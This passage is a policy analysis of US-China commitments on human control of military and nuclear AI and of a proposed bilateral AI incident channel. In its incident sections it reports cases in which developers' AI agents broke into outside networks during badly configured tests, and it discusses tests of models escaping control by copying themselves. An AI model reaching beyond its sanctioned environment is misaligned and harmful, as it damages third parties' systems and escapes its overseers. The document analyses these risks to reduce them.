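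WUTC (2024), an American public radio station, reported that this was the first time China had made this statement. Officials have said little about how they persuaded each other. The fullest public account is The White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), a transcript of reporters questioning Biden's national security adviser that day. One reporter assumed that the two sides had negotiated the sentence in advance and asked whether Beijing had changed its position. Sullivan replied, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today." Biden and Xi had met at Woodside, near San Francisco, a year earlier.

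Another reporter said that China had recently refused to sign a text from a conference in Seoul that ruled out AI in nuclear launches. Sullivan didn't dispute this but said he couldn't speak for Chinese decision-making. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, cited earlier reports that Washington had been pushing a reluctant Beijing, and thought this reluctance might explain why the Chinese readout left the commitment until the last sentence of its main body. The position of a sentence is weak evidence, and the ministry's second account weakens it further, but the refusal in Seoul also suggests that Beijing was reluctant.

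The wording may help explain why China accepted in Lima what it had refused elsewhere. In a joint paper for a 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France promised to keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on the use of nuclear weapons. "Informing" would include the warnings and advice that reach a leader before the decision, and "executing" would include what the armed forces do afterwards. The Lima sentence has neither word, which makes it a narrower promise. China may have found that easier to accept, though no negotiator has said so, and experts from both countries had already discussed the principle for years in track-two talks.

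Sullivan made fairly modest claims about the result. He was worried that, in the long term, two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on "basically anything" about nuclear weapons or AI. He did not believe that anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons to an AI system. He wanted to start with a basic principle and build on it. When a reporter asked whether Trump would carry out what Biden had agreed, Sullivan said he had no assurances.

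### Three accounts of Shenzhen

Bessent described the newer understanding on CNBC on 20 November 2026, the day after Trump and Xi met. The Straits Times quotes three versions from the interview. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", then that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Later he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Mint's separate report draws on the same interview, so both articles rely on Bessent's account alone.

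VOA found that no written statement from the talks included the understanding. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi saying that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". It presents this as Xi's view, does not report that Trump agreed, and does not mention military use. The United States had still not published a readout by 20 November, according to The Straits Times.

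Trump gave a third account at the White House that day. "Problem is, it may be too super," he said of super intelligence, and announced that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". He was describing a future step, whereas Bessent described something the two countries had already agreed. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that nobody had announced what the guardrails would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. Frudd's *Bessent* (2026), in The Epoch Times, reported that the White House did not answer a request for further comment.

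The three accounts share only the general idea of restraint. Xi may have accepted a specific rule on military operations that his officials left out of the readout. Or the two men may have discussed human control in general terms, and Bessent may have added the military meaning himself. The first explanation has a precedent, because Beijing's first readout in Lima also omitted military AI. But the Foreign Ministry added it within hours, and no Chinese official is known to have done the same after Shenzhen. Bessent also made his wording harder for Beijing to endorse by calling Chinese AI models "dangerous" in the same interview and blaming them for AI-based attacks.

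That day, Trump, Xi and President Vladimir Putin of Russia issued the *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (Xinhua, 2026), in which they reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The declaration has four short points and does not mention AI or human control.

### What the words cover

| | Lima, 2024 | Shenzhen, 2026 |
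|---|---|---|
| Source of the wording | Both governments' readouts | Bessent's interview |
| Technology | None named | "SI" |
| Weapons | Nuclear | Any |
| Decision | To use the weapons | "Any" military decision, or only "major" actions and operations |
| The person's role | Control | Involvement |

The Lima sentence appears in a paragraph about AI but does not name AI. This makes it stronger in one respect, because a government that built an automatic launch system could not excuse itself by arguing that the software was too simple to count as AI. Bessent's wording would leave room for that argument because it applies only to "SI".

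Both governments spoke in Lima of the need to *maintain* human control, which implies that they already had it and didn't need to change anything. They also didn't specify which human they meant, so the wording would cover a president or a submarine captain whom a president had authorized in advance.

The Lima commitment covers the decision to *use* nuclear weapons, but not the steps that come before it. Software could still put missile crews on higher alert or send submarines to sea, and the other country might take those moves for preparations to attack. The commitment also leaves out conventional weapons, even when they threaten nuclear forces. If an autonomous weapon destroyed a country's missile-warning satellites, that country might expect a nuclear strike to follow, but the attack on the satellites would not violate the commitment.

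Bessent's first version, about "any military decisions", is the widest, and neither government is likely to have meant it literally. Warships of both countries carry guns that can track and shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because a crew may have only seconds to react. Requiring a person to take part in every military decision would make these guns much less useful, and the rule would also apply to software that chooses a route for a supply truck.

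The versions limited to "major" actions are more plausible, but they need a definition of "major". Defining it by the size of the force would work badly, because one uncrewed boat could start a war by sinking a coastguard ship near a disputed reef, while a flight of 500 unarmed survey drones would be fairly harmless. Defining it by likely consequences would require a commander to predict the other side's reaction before knowing whether the rule applied. The two sides could avoid this by listing specific actions, such as any attack on a crewed ship or aircraft, or on the other country's territory.

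The word "launched" limits the third version further, because it requires human involvement only when an operation begins. If a general ordered a two-week drone campaign and left software to choose every target after that, the campaign would satisfy Bessent's third version but probably not his first.

Involvement is also a weaker requirement than control. An officer who watches a screen but cannot stop an attack is in some sense involved, and so is one who has ten seconds to object. In the Brookings and Tsinghua dialogue, the Chinese experts expected a person to confirm an action at critical points, and the American experts expected an operator who understands the target. Bessent's wording requires neither. "Control", the word both governments used in Lima, would be better, though it also needs explaining.

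### An early-warning alarm, with invented numbers

All the figures in this example are invented. A country uses an AI system to interpret satellite images and warn of nuclear attack. If missiles are on their way, the system raises an alarm 99 times out of 100. On a day without an attack, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of raising a false alarm, or about one every three years. Relations with the adversary are calm, and the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000.

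To find the chance that an alarm is real, imagine ten million such days. There are attacks on 100 of them, and the system detects 99. On the other 9,999,900 days it raises about 10,000 false alarms. Of roughly 10,099 alarms in all, 99 are real, which is just under 1 per cent. As a formula, with the chance of a real alarm in the numerator and the chance of any alarm in the denominator:

(0.99 × 0.00001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.0098

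An officer now has six minutes to tell the president whether an alarm is genuine. The screen shows incoming missiles and the figure "99%", which is the share of real attacks that the system detects. A frightened officer can easily mistake it for the chance that this alarm is genuine. The officer reports an attack, and the president, who has no other information, orders a nuclear launch.

In this scenario, the country has kept the Lima commitment, because a human decided to use nuclear weapons. It has also kept Bessent's versions, because two people were involved. But no one had attacked the country, and the president acted on a machine's mistake and a misleading number on a screen.

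Changing the assumptions shows what would have helped.

| Situation | Chance of attack that day | Chance that the alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| Calm period | 1 in 100,000 | 1% |
| Calm period, one-tenth as many false alarms | 1 in 100,000 | 9% |
| Crisis, original system | 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| Calm period, a second independent system also raises an alarm | 1 in 100,000 | 91% |

Even if better software cut false alarms by 90%, about ten out of eleven alarms in a calm period would still be false. The same alarm deserves much more attention in a crisis, so an officer can't judge it from the system's accuracy alone. If another AI program estimates how likely an attack is, a mistake in that estimate can make a false alarm look convincing.

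A second system helps most when its errors are independent of the first system's. The 91 per cent figure depends on that independence and on the two systems being equally accurate. Radar stations with their own software might come close to being independent. If one AI model interprets both the radar and the satellite data, a single fault could set off both alarms, and the second would add little. The officer would also need enough time to wait for the second result.

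In this example, a fully automatic system would have launched on all 10,000 false alarms, while an officer who knew that 99 in 100 calm-period alarms are false would have stopped nearly all of them. The Lima commitment rules out the automatic system. To also protect the president from the bad warning, the two governments would need something like the word "informing" in the 2022 paper, followed by detailed rules on what the officer must know and check. They could also decide never to launch on a warning alone. A country whose weapons can survive a first strike can wait until a warhead has exploded.

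### Published policy on autonomous weapons

The United States has published rules for its own forces. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation, and the directive does not require a person to approve each attack. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces receive them. Exceptions include supervised systems that defend a ship or base against a sudden attack.

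China has mostly published diplomatic positions. In a 2021 paper on military AI, it called on countries to keep weapon systems under human control. Its 2022 paper defined a very narrow category of "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which the Chinese glossary later adopted. These papers cover what countries in general should do or ban, but don't establish who in the Chinese army must approve a weapon or what an officer must know before using one. The army may have internal rules on this, but in January 2025 the Americans in the Brookings dialogue were still waiting to see them.

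The American rules set out a procedure that officers can look up and foreign governments can criticise, while the Chinese papers offer a principle with little to test. Despite their length, the American rules allow a weapon that has passed review to select and attack targets by itself. If Trump had agreed to human involvement in "any" military decision, the Pentagon would have to rewrite its directive. The narrower versions would require little or no change, which is another reason to think Bessent meant those.

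American plans also point towards more autonomy. On 30 September 2026, seven weeks before Shenzhen, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones, according to Frudd. The command is compatible with Bessent's account if people still order the operations, but it will increase the number of decisions that are hard to classify, because "major" is undefined. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June to preserve human judgment and accountability in the armed forces and to stop soldiers from losing skills to AI, but Congress has not passed them. A statute would be a firmer commitment than an interview because a later president could not simply ignore it.

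### Why neither side can check, and what the promises can still do

Sullivan distinguished arms control, which concerns how many weapons a country has and where it deploys them, from risk reduction, which he described as practices for avoiding mistakes and miscalculation. Satellites can help verify arms control by counting missile silos, but they can't show whether an officer weighed a warning or just accepted it. To check that, inspectors would have to study the software and procedures of nuclear command, which each government protects closely because an enemy who understood them might learn how to disable them. A software update could also remove the approval step the day after the inspectors left. A more basic problem with Shenzhen is that the governments have no agreed text to check anything against.

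This matters less for the Lima statement than for the Shenzhen understanding. Neither president has much reason to let a machine start a nuclear war, so each would probably keep control of that decision even without a promise from the other. In conventional war, the pressure to act faster gives each side a reason to cheat on the Shenzhen understanding and to suspect the other of cheating.

The promise to keep nuclear use under human control may be useful even though nobody can verify it. Both governments have now published the same phrase, so their officials can start discussing warning systems without first arguing over the principle. Kitsch Liao, the Atlantic Council analyst, told VOA there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or escalate a war. If they used invented numbers, American and Chinese officers could work through the early-warning case together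 without revealing anything about their real systems.

Each president can also carry out a promise by issuing orders to his own military. An order could require early-warning officers to report whether a second system agrees with the first, or list the attacks that need approval from an officer of a given rank. Such orders would reduce the danger to both countries even if the other side never saw them. No such orders are public. Eight days after Bessent's interview, neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to the headline of *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

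Other people can quote a published promise. If China automated its nuclear launch decisions and the United States found out, American diplomats could cite the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account of the Lima meeting. They would have a weaker case after an autonomous Chinese attack with conventional weapons, because Beijing has published only Xi's general remark about human control. Chinese diplomats could cite the US treasury secretary's much more specific words to Washington.

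The three-way dialogue on nuclear risks would be a natural place to repeat the Lima commitment and bring Russia into it. However, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, in *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), called trilateral nuclear negotiations "neither fair nor realistic" at this stage, because China has far fewer warheads than the other two. That is a reasonable objection to talks about the size of arsenals, but it has little bearing on who decides to use them, since a country with a few hundred warheads needs a reliable warning system as much as a country with thousands.

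## How an AI incident channel would work

Each government has published one sentence about the incident channel. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes both as promising "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, pointed out that the White House had not explained what would count as an incident, and Beijing had not done so either. In the ministers' talks before the summit, the US had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security, but neither government's sentence includes that limit.

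Bessent has since said that either government should be able to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving its own models. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not cover who would staff the channel, which incidents would trigger an alert or what the receiving government should do next. The governments also haven't published what information they would share, and no later announcement is known to have settled these questions.

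Bessent's phrase about each side's own models works well for a closed American model on American servers but badly for open-weight models. If someone in a third country uses a Chinese open-weight model to break into an American bank, Beijing may know nothing about it and may deny that the model is still Chinese in any useful sense. The phrase also doesn't clearly cover a government that has found an intruder and wants to ask whose it is.

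### The incidents behind the proposal

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how long a developer can take to recognise its own agents. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI realised on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered three organisations' systems during badly configured tests, some as early as April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). The Australian case also began in a training and evaluation exercise, in June. OpenAI said a model had entered non-public parts of a Medicare statistics service, and EconoTimes reports that the company found no evidence of access to individual patients' records.

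A Chinese ministry that found an American AI agent in its network would have plenty of reason to think the United States was attacking it, whereas Australia had little. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, warns that agents could hack into a rival country's critical infrastructure and could also reach military networks connected to nuclear command. She notes that the 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review leaves open a nuclear response to some non-nuclear attacks with strategic effects, possibly including cyberattacks. None of the 2026 incidents was nearly that serious, but they make an accidental intrusion harder to dismiss as far-fetched.

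### Detection and the duty to report

A government knows where its own missiles are, but it would have to learn about a runaway AI agent from a company, which may not have noticed that anything is wrong. Al-Sayed therefore thinks a government channel is pointless without regulation of those companies. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, similarly told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other.

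No general federal law in the United States requires an AI developer to report an incident of this kind, but some state laws do. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* describes California's SB 53, which requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", including theft of a model's parameters and some losses of control. They have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act sets a window of about 72 hours but takes effect only on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The reports go to state officials, and there is no published procedure for passing them to whoever would contact Beijing.

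According to GCSP, China also requires organisations that run computer networks to report the more serious cyber incidents within hours, under rules that its Cyberspace Administration put into force in November 2025. These reports would alert Beijing promptly to an attack on a Chinese network. They would do less to reveal that a Chinese company's AI agent had damaged a network abroad, because the victim would be outside the regulator's jurisdiction.

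In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a proposal from the think tank IAPS, Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh concede that incident reporting is underdeveloped in both countries. They would start building the channel anyway, because mature domestic reporting systems might take too long to develop. This is sensible as long as nobody treats a lack of reports as evidence that no incidents have happened.

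### Which incidents to report

The two governments have not agreed on a threshold for using the channel, and published proposals differ. Triolo suggests that an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to internet resources in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm. *Incident reporting*, a policy proposal, sets numerical thresholds. The Australian intrusion is a case where the choice of threshold matters.

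| Proposal | What would trigger a notice | Would a case like the Australian one qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Triolo | Unauthorised access by an autonomous agent | Yes |
| Chan | Serious physical or economic harm | Probably not |
| Elmgren and Koh | Danger to life or property that needs an urgent, large-scale response | Probably not |
| *Incident reporting* | Death or serious harm to more than one person, losses above $200,000, or a serious breach or disruption of critical infrastructure for over an hour | Only if the portal counts as critical infrastructure |
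| The American proposal of September 2026 | A threat to national security | Unclear |

A threshold based on harm limits the number of notices, but harm often becomes clear only after days of investigation, and by then the other government may have drawn its own conclusions. A threshold based on access triggers notices much earlier, though companies might have to report many intrusions that turn out to be trivial. The $200,000 figure has the same problem, since an ordinary computer failure at a medium-sized business can cost that much.

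The two governments could use both kinds. They would send a short technical notice if an AI agent gained unauthorised access to a hospital, power company or government network, and senior officials would hold a call if there was evidence of serious harm. This arrangement fits what Melanie Sisson told VOA, that both countries' leaders should hear quickly about any incident affecting nuclear command or similarly critical infrastructure.

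Sisson also distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. This distinction is useful for deciding what to do afterwards, but not for deciding whether to send the first notice, because nobody may know in the first hours which kind of incident it is. Elmgren and Koh would exclude clearly adversarial incidents that have been attributed to a state, so a government could still send a notice while the cause is uncertain.

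### Who sends the message, and what is in it

A government that receives a warning has to know it is genuine, especially now that AI can imitate an official's voice. The United States and China could already confirm a sender's identity through their presidential telephone link, their military one or their embassies, but they have not published an authentication procedure for AI incidents. A dedicated encrypted link between two offices would solve most of this problem. It would confirm who sent a message but not whether the message was accurate, because the facts would still come from a company whose account the sending government may not have checked.

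The offices don't exist yet either. Triolo thinks the line would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety institutions. Elmgren and Koh suggest the State Department with CAISI on the American side, and the Foreign Ministry with the Cyberspace Administration on the Chinese side. Each pair would combine diplomats with people who can understand a technical report. But the Treasury and China's trade negotiators agreed on the channel, so they would first have to hand it over to these agencies.

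Elmgren and Koh also want civilian hosts for the channel, because China has often cut military contacts in a dispute. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposes a military hotline instead (Baptista and Chen, 2026, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*). He worries that one country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity and that the other country would mistake the response for an attack. Jiang's hotline would be faster for a runaway drone, but most of the 2026 incidents began in company tests, so a civilian office is the better place to start, as long as it can reach the military.

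The message needs a standard form. American and Chinese officials don't share one, but Elmgren and Koh list existing frameworks that the two sides could adapt, including one from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. A usable form would give the time, the affected system, the type of agent, whether the agent was still running and the name of a technical contact. It would also need a field for how certain the sender is, because on the first day a government will often be able to say honestly only that it is still investigating. Baptista and Chen describe a hotline on which a government could say that an AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

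No public proposal or agreement requires the receiving government to do anything. Elmgren and Koh want a voluntary channel without enforceable commitments, which should make it easier to agree on. The two sides could still agree that the receiver should at least acknowledge a message within an hour, pass it to the people defending the affected network and name someone to answer questions. Without an acknowledgement, the sender can't tell whether the other side is calm, angry or hasn't seen the message.

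### What the two sides would have to reveal

Triolo thinks a channel could survive periods of tension, depending on how well it protects sensitive information. A useful notice from Washington might reveal that an unreleased American model can get past a certain kind of defence, and a useful reply from Beijing might reveal which Chinese systems have that weakness. Each government's intelligence service would want the information the other disclosed.

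Chan has long favoured a limited exchange. Before the May summit, he wanted the two countries to share "limited information about AI misuse or safety incidents", a proposal that Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* quotes with approval. More recently, he has suggested starting with technical information that doesn't expose sensitive details. For an intrusion, this could mean sharing the internet addresses the agent used and the time it stopped, but not the model's parameters or a full record of its reasoning. The receiving country could use this information to block the agent, but could not confirm that the intrusion was an accident.

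Companies also have secrets to protect, so an American developer might delay reporting an incident to Washington if it expected the report to reach a Chinese competitor or a court. Neither government has published rules limiting how the other could use information from the channel.

### An agent in a Chinese hospital

In a hypothetical case, an American company tests an agent on a practice network. A setup mistake lets the agent reach the internet, and it enters the network of a hospital in Chengdu. The hospital shuts down its appointment system as a precaution and diverts some ambulances. No patient is hurt.

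| Time after entry | What the American side knows | What the Chinese side knows |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | The company believes the test is going normally. Washington knows nothing. | The hospital sees an intruder using American servers. It can't tell whether this is a person or a program. |
| One day | An engineer has found the mistake and stopped the agent. The company has incomplete records and has called its lawyers, but not necessarily the government. | The authorities have the hospital's records and know which American firm owns the servers. They don't know who rented them. |
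| One week | The company can explain most of what the agent did. Washington has that explanation but has not verified all of it. | Investigators know which systems the intruder entered. They can't see the instructions the company gave the agent. |

The channel has to carry questions as well as warnings, because in the first hour no American official has a warning to send. Beijing could send the first useful message by giving Washington the server addresses and asking whether anyone recognises them. CAISI could then call the main developers, and the company might find its mistake that afternoon instead of the next day.

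Suppose Washington reports a day later that an American company's AI agent entered the hospital's computer systems during a test, that no government agency ordered it, and that the company has stopped it. Beijing could treat this notice as a confession, publish it, demand compensation and cite it whenever Americans complain about Chinese hacking. American lawyers would expect this and try to make the notice vague or delay it. The two governments could reduce the problem by agreeing in advance that a notice does not admit legal responsibility and that neither side will publish one without asking the other first.

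Beijing could also take the notice for a cover story, because a spy agency would describe a failed operation the same way. The suspicion would be stronger if the hospital treats army officers. Spies don't normally report an intrusion that the victim has missed, so an early notice would be more believable than one that arrives after China has complained. The company's records would also help, but Chinese investigators would want to check them against the hospital's own, which again raises the problem of secrets.

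The warning could sound like a threat. An honest notice might add that the agent had probably entered other Chinese networks that the company couldn't yet identify. The Americans would mean this as a request to look for damage, but a Chinese general might take it as a boast about what American AI can do. Listing addresses to block would make the purpose clearer, as would having used the same wording in earlier notices about much smaller accidents.

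A notice sent after a week would contain more facts but be less useful, because the Chinese authorities might already have publicly accused the United States and would find it embarrassing to withdraw the accusation. Under California's law, the company might still have another week to file its report, and it might not have to report an intrusion that injured nobody.

### How earlier lines performed

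| Line | Purpose | Record |
|---|---|---|
| US-Soviet leaders' hotline, set up after the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis | Urgent messages between leaders | Used dozens of times |
| US-Russian Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, agreed in 1987 | Notices required by arms control agreements | More than 25,000 notices under one treaty by early 2023 |
| US-China Defense Telephone Link, agreed in 2008 | Calls between defence officials | Useful in 2020; China refused a call in 2023 |
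| US-China cyber hotline, agreed in 2015 and set up in 2016 | Cybercrime and related issues | No public figures on its use |

In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to call his Chinese counterpart on the Defense Telephone Link. China refused the call, and its Defence Ministry said Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere" (Freeman and McFarland, 2026). Their paper, *Seatbelts for Speeders*, describes similar trouble outside that link. Jiang Zemin would not take Bill Clinton's call for several days after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. When a Chinese fighter and an American spy plane collided in 2001, the Foreign Ministry took 12 hours to answer the US ambassador.

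The military link is also slow by design. Elmgren and Koh report that a call requires 48 hours' notice. In the hospital case, an American official who asked for a call as soon as the company found its mistake would get through on the third day.

The same link worked in late 2020, when General Mark Milley used it to assure his Chinese counterpart that Trump was not about to start a conflict before the American election. Freeman and McFarland think China welcomed the contact because it thought an attack might be imminent. Unofficial talks had also helped by passing China's worries to the Pentagon. In 2023, by contrast, a Chinese minister who took the call would have had to account for a Chinese balloon.

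An American warning about an American agent is closer to the 2020 call, since the caller would be explaining its own side's conduct. If a Chinese agent got loose, Beijing would have to make the embarrassing call, and its record of making such calls is much less encouraging. The channel might therefore work better for warnings from Washington than from Beijing, at least at first.

The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, by contrast, are staffed around the clock and exchange short notices in fixed formats, mostly to report what arms control agreements require. The US State Department counted more than 25,000 notices under the New START treaty alone between 2011 and early 2023, or about six a day. An officer sending a required notice doesn't have to decide whether it is wise to contact Moscow.

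Those figures don't prove that the centres prevented a war. The centres carried messages through years of bad relations, but in 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START and stopped sending notices under it. Their staff had a definite duty, a standard form and daily practice, and both governments wanted the information. The Defense Telephone Link has had little of this. The cyber hotline is the precedent closest in subject to AI, but there is no record of its use from which to judge whether China treats technical calls differently from military ones.

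### The case against a hotline, and the reply

Freeman and McFarland think Washington should stop expecting crisis lines with Beijing to work in a crisis. They write that Chinese leaders believe such lines make it safer for American forces to operate near China, when Beijing wants those forces to leave. Chinese strategists also see crises as chances to show resolve and gain leverage, so a quick call may remove an advantage. Junior officials, they add, are afraid to talk to Americans until the leadership has decided how to respond, which can take days. China-US Focus had already judged in 2024 that an AI incidents hotline would be "of questionable value", given the record of earlier lines. Kimmel sees the unanswered call over the 2023 balloon as a possible "prologue" to what would happen with an AI hotline.

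The first of these arguments needs some adjustment for AI, because the American navy intends to keep sailing near China, whereas no American company intends to break into a Chinese hospital. Beijing could still object that a channel lets American companies run careless tests and apologise afterwards. But the Center for American Progress says in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that the Communist Party probably sees an American laboratory rushing out a new model as its greatest risk from uncontrollable AI. If so, Beijing would have a selfish reason to read every notice. The think tank recommends an "AI red phone", though it acknowledges that such lines have a mixed history.

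A technical notice doesn't need a conversation. An engineer can send a few lines about an intrusion and another can block the addresses, without a minister having to sound calm or conciliatory. Freeman and McFarland themselves suggest a text line on which a junior official could acknowledge a message without formally replying, borrowing an idea from the risk researcher Christian Ruhl. This addresses their point about Chinese hierarchy only if the leadership has approved the acknowledgements in advance. The line would not change Beijing's behaviour in a major crisis, when Chinese leaders might order the office to stop answering.

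Such a line would be more likely to last if it were used regularly. Elmgren and Koh want exchanges outside emergencies to keep it in working order. In NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, distinguishes continuous sharing of safety knowledge from a formal report to a government about one incident. American and Chinese staff could begin with continuous sharing, for instance by sending weekly test messages and describing incidents that are already over. The Center for American Progress proposed that the United States brief Chinese officials on the Hugging Face break-in and let them ask questions. Much of that story is already public, so Washington would give away little, and the number of questions Chinese officials asked would be an early sign of whether anyone in Beijing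 was ready to use the line.

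## Which subjects the two sides can usefully discuss

An incident channel is useful only after something has gone wrong, so the two governments need other subjects for their regular meetings. Good subjects are hard to find because they must matter to both sides and allow progress, and discussing them must not help a rival build more dangerous systems. Kimmel thinks the two countries will never agree on censorship, for example, so discussing it would be unproductive. A seminar on getting AI models to find software flaws would interest both sides and produce quick results, but it would also make each side better able to attack the other.

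Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) describe this case in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* and point out that both countries wanted to avoid accidents and that the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. Safety is harder to separate from capability in AI. For example, developers often train a model on people's ratings of its answers, which makes the model easier to control but also more useful to whoever owns it, including a military.

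Kimmel would also ask which safety efforts are less likely to succeed without the other government's involvement. He wants Washington to invite public comments on this question from companies and researchers, as it invited comments on the new US-China Board of Trade.

### What people can say without helping a rival

In *Topics for track IIs*, an IAPS paper, Guest and Williams (2024) choose subjects for such talks by checking each for two risks. The first is "proliferation", meaning that the discussion would spread information about how to build AI systems with greater offensive or dual-use (both civilian and military) abilities. The second is "unintended capabilities disclosure", meaning that the discussion would reveal, against a government's wishes, how capable its country's systems are.

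Whether a subject is suitable depends largely on whether people can have a worthwhile conversation about it using only public information. Two experts can safely discuss a published paper about a model that went on deceiving people after safety training. But if one of them describes the same behaviour in an unreleased model, the other learns something about what that model can do. The unreleased model would often be the more interesting case, so a group that sticks strictly to public information gives up some of the value of meeting.

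People can also reveal capabilities by accident. If an engineer mentions that a company has started testing for a particular danger, listeners may infer that its newest model poses that danger. A delegation that keeps raising AI-designed bioweapons may give the same impression, rightly or wrongly. A rival could use such information to target a weakness, or act more boldly because it knows what it is facing. Guest and Williams are less sure that disclosure would speed up the AI race, since it could correct an exaggerated fear as easily as create one.

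The method removes dangerous subjects but doesn't rank the rest by value, and Guest and Williams don't say how much risk a given benefit would justify. They also wrote mainly for track two, where scientists must guess what their government would object to. Officials have more freedom when their government has permitted them to reveal a capability.

Bucknall and colleagues did a similar exercise for joint technical work, assessing four areas of research against four risks: that the work would advance AI everywhere, help the rival more, expose other national secrets, or give someone a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software. They judged that rivals could more easily cooperate on verification methods and on protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, than on infrastructure and evaluations. A shared computing cluster is riskier than a protocol because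 it can be used to train any kind of model, while a protocol can record what both sides already know. The 22 authors argued for these conclusions without data or numerical scores, and did not compare the benefits of the four areas.

### Biological tests, model weights and evaluations

To find out how much a model could help someone make a biological weapon, testers try to draw out its full ability by changing the instructions they give it or training it further. A full account of their methods would also show others how to get dangerous help from a model. Guest and Williams therefore consider tests of offensive abilities riskier to share than tests of whether a model can escape human control. They allow for an exception if a rival seems likely to cause an accident and unlikely to use the ability itself, but neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to trust the other that much.

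The two sides could still discuss what a biological or chemical test should measure. Siddiqui and colleagues describe a Chinese state-linked think tank whose tests of models grouped hazardous chemicals with gambling and pornography as forbidden content. The Biden administration wanted to know how much a model helped someone develop a weapon, compared with the internet alone. A model that refuses to name a poison but gives good advice on a project described in harmless terms might pass the Chinese test and fail the American one. Delegates could discuss this difference without exchanging any test questions. They could also discuss who should see the results and what a developer should do after a bad result.

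Model weights, or parameters, are worth stealing because a thief can use them to run the model without the developer's safeguards. Siddiqui and colleagues found concern about this in both countries. The Biden administration wanted developers to report how they protected their weights, and the Chinese company Tencent described measures against leaks inside a company. But American efforts to prevent theft are partly aimed at China, so an American who explained a company's defences in detail might help a likely thief. Guest and Williams give such explanations as an example of what to avoid.

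Bucknall and colleagues suggest working on common standards instead, as countries have done for encryption. Governments can agree on how a secure device should behave while each builds its own and keeps the details secret. Researchers could also look for ways to let outsiders check a company's security without giving them access to its models' weights.

Such standards would be less useful for many leading Chinese models, because a company that plans to publish its weights only has to guard them until release. The talks would also have to cover the decision to publish. Guest and Williams found China's position on publishing weights unclear, because its government worries about terrorists misusing AI but also says that all countries should have equal rights to develop and use it.

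Tests of whether a model could evade human control, for instance by copying itself to another server, are easier to discuss. It is hard to see how a rival could turn that ability into a weapon, so Guest and Williams think experts could exchange some technical details. The experts might explain how to simulate the effects of a model's actions, so that it doesn't send real phishing emails during a test. Some risk remains, because a method for measuring how well an agent works alone also helps people build better agents.

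Bucknall and colleagues are more cautious about evaluations. They note that telling a language model to "think step by step" significantly improved its results on many tasks, and that developers later built this instruction into some of their models. Testers can therefore discover techniques that end up in products. The two papers disagree less than this suggests, because Guest and Williams picked out the safer parts of the field, while Bucknall and colleagues judged all of it. Bucknall and colleagues also see room for work on making tests reliable. For instance, testers in both countries want to detect when a model scores well because the test questions were in its training data.

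The two sides could also usefully discuss how to keep an agent inside its test environment, since several of the incidents of 2026 began with badly configured tests. A rival would learn little about building agents from a checklist for isolating a test network, and each country would be safer if the other used it.

### What similar wording proves

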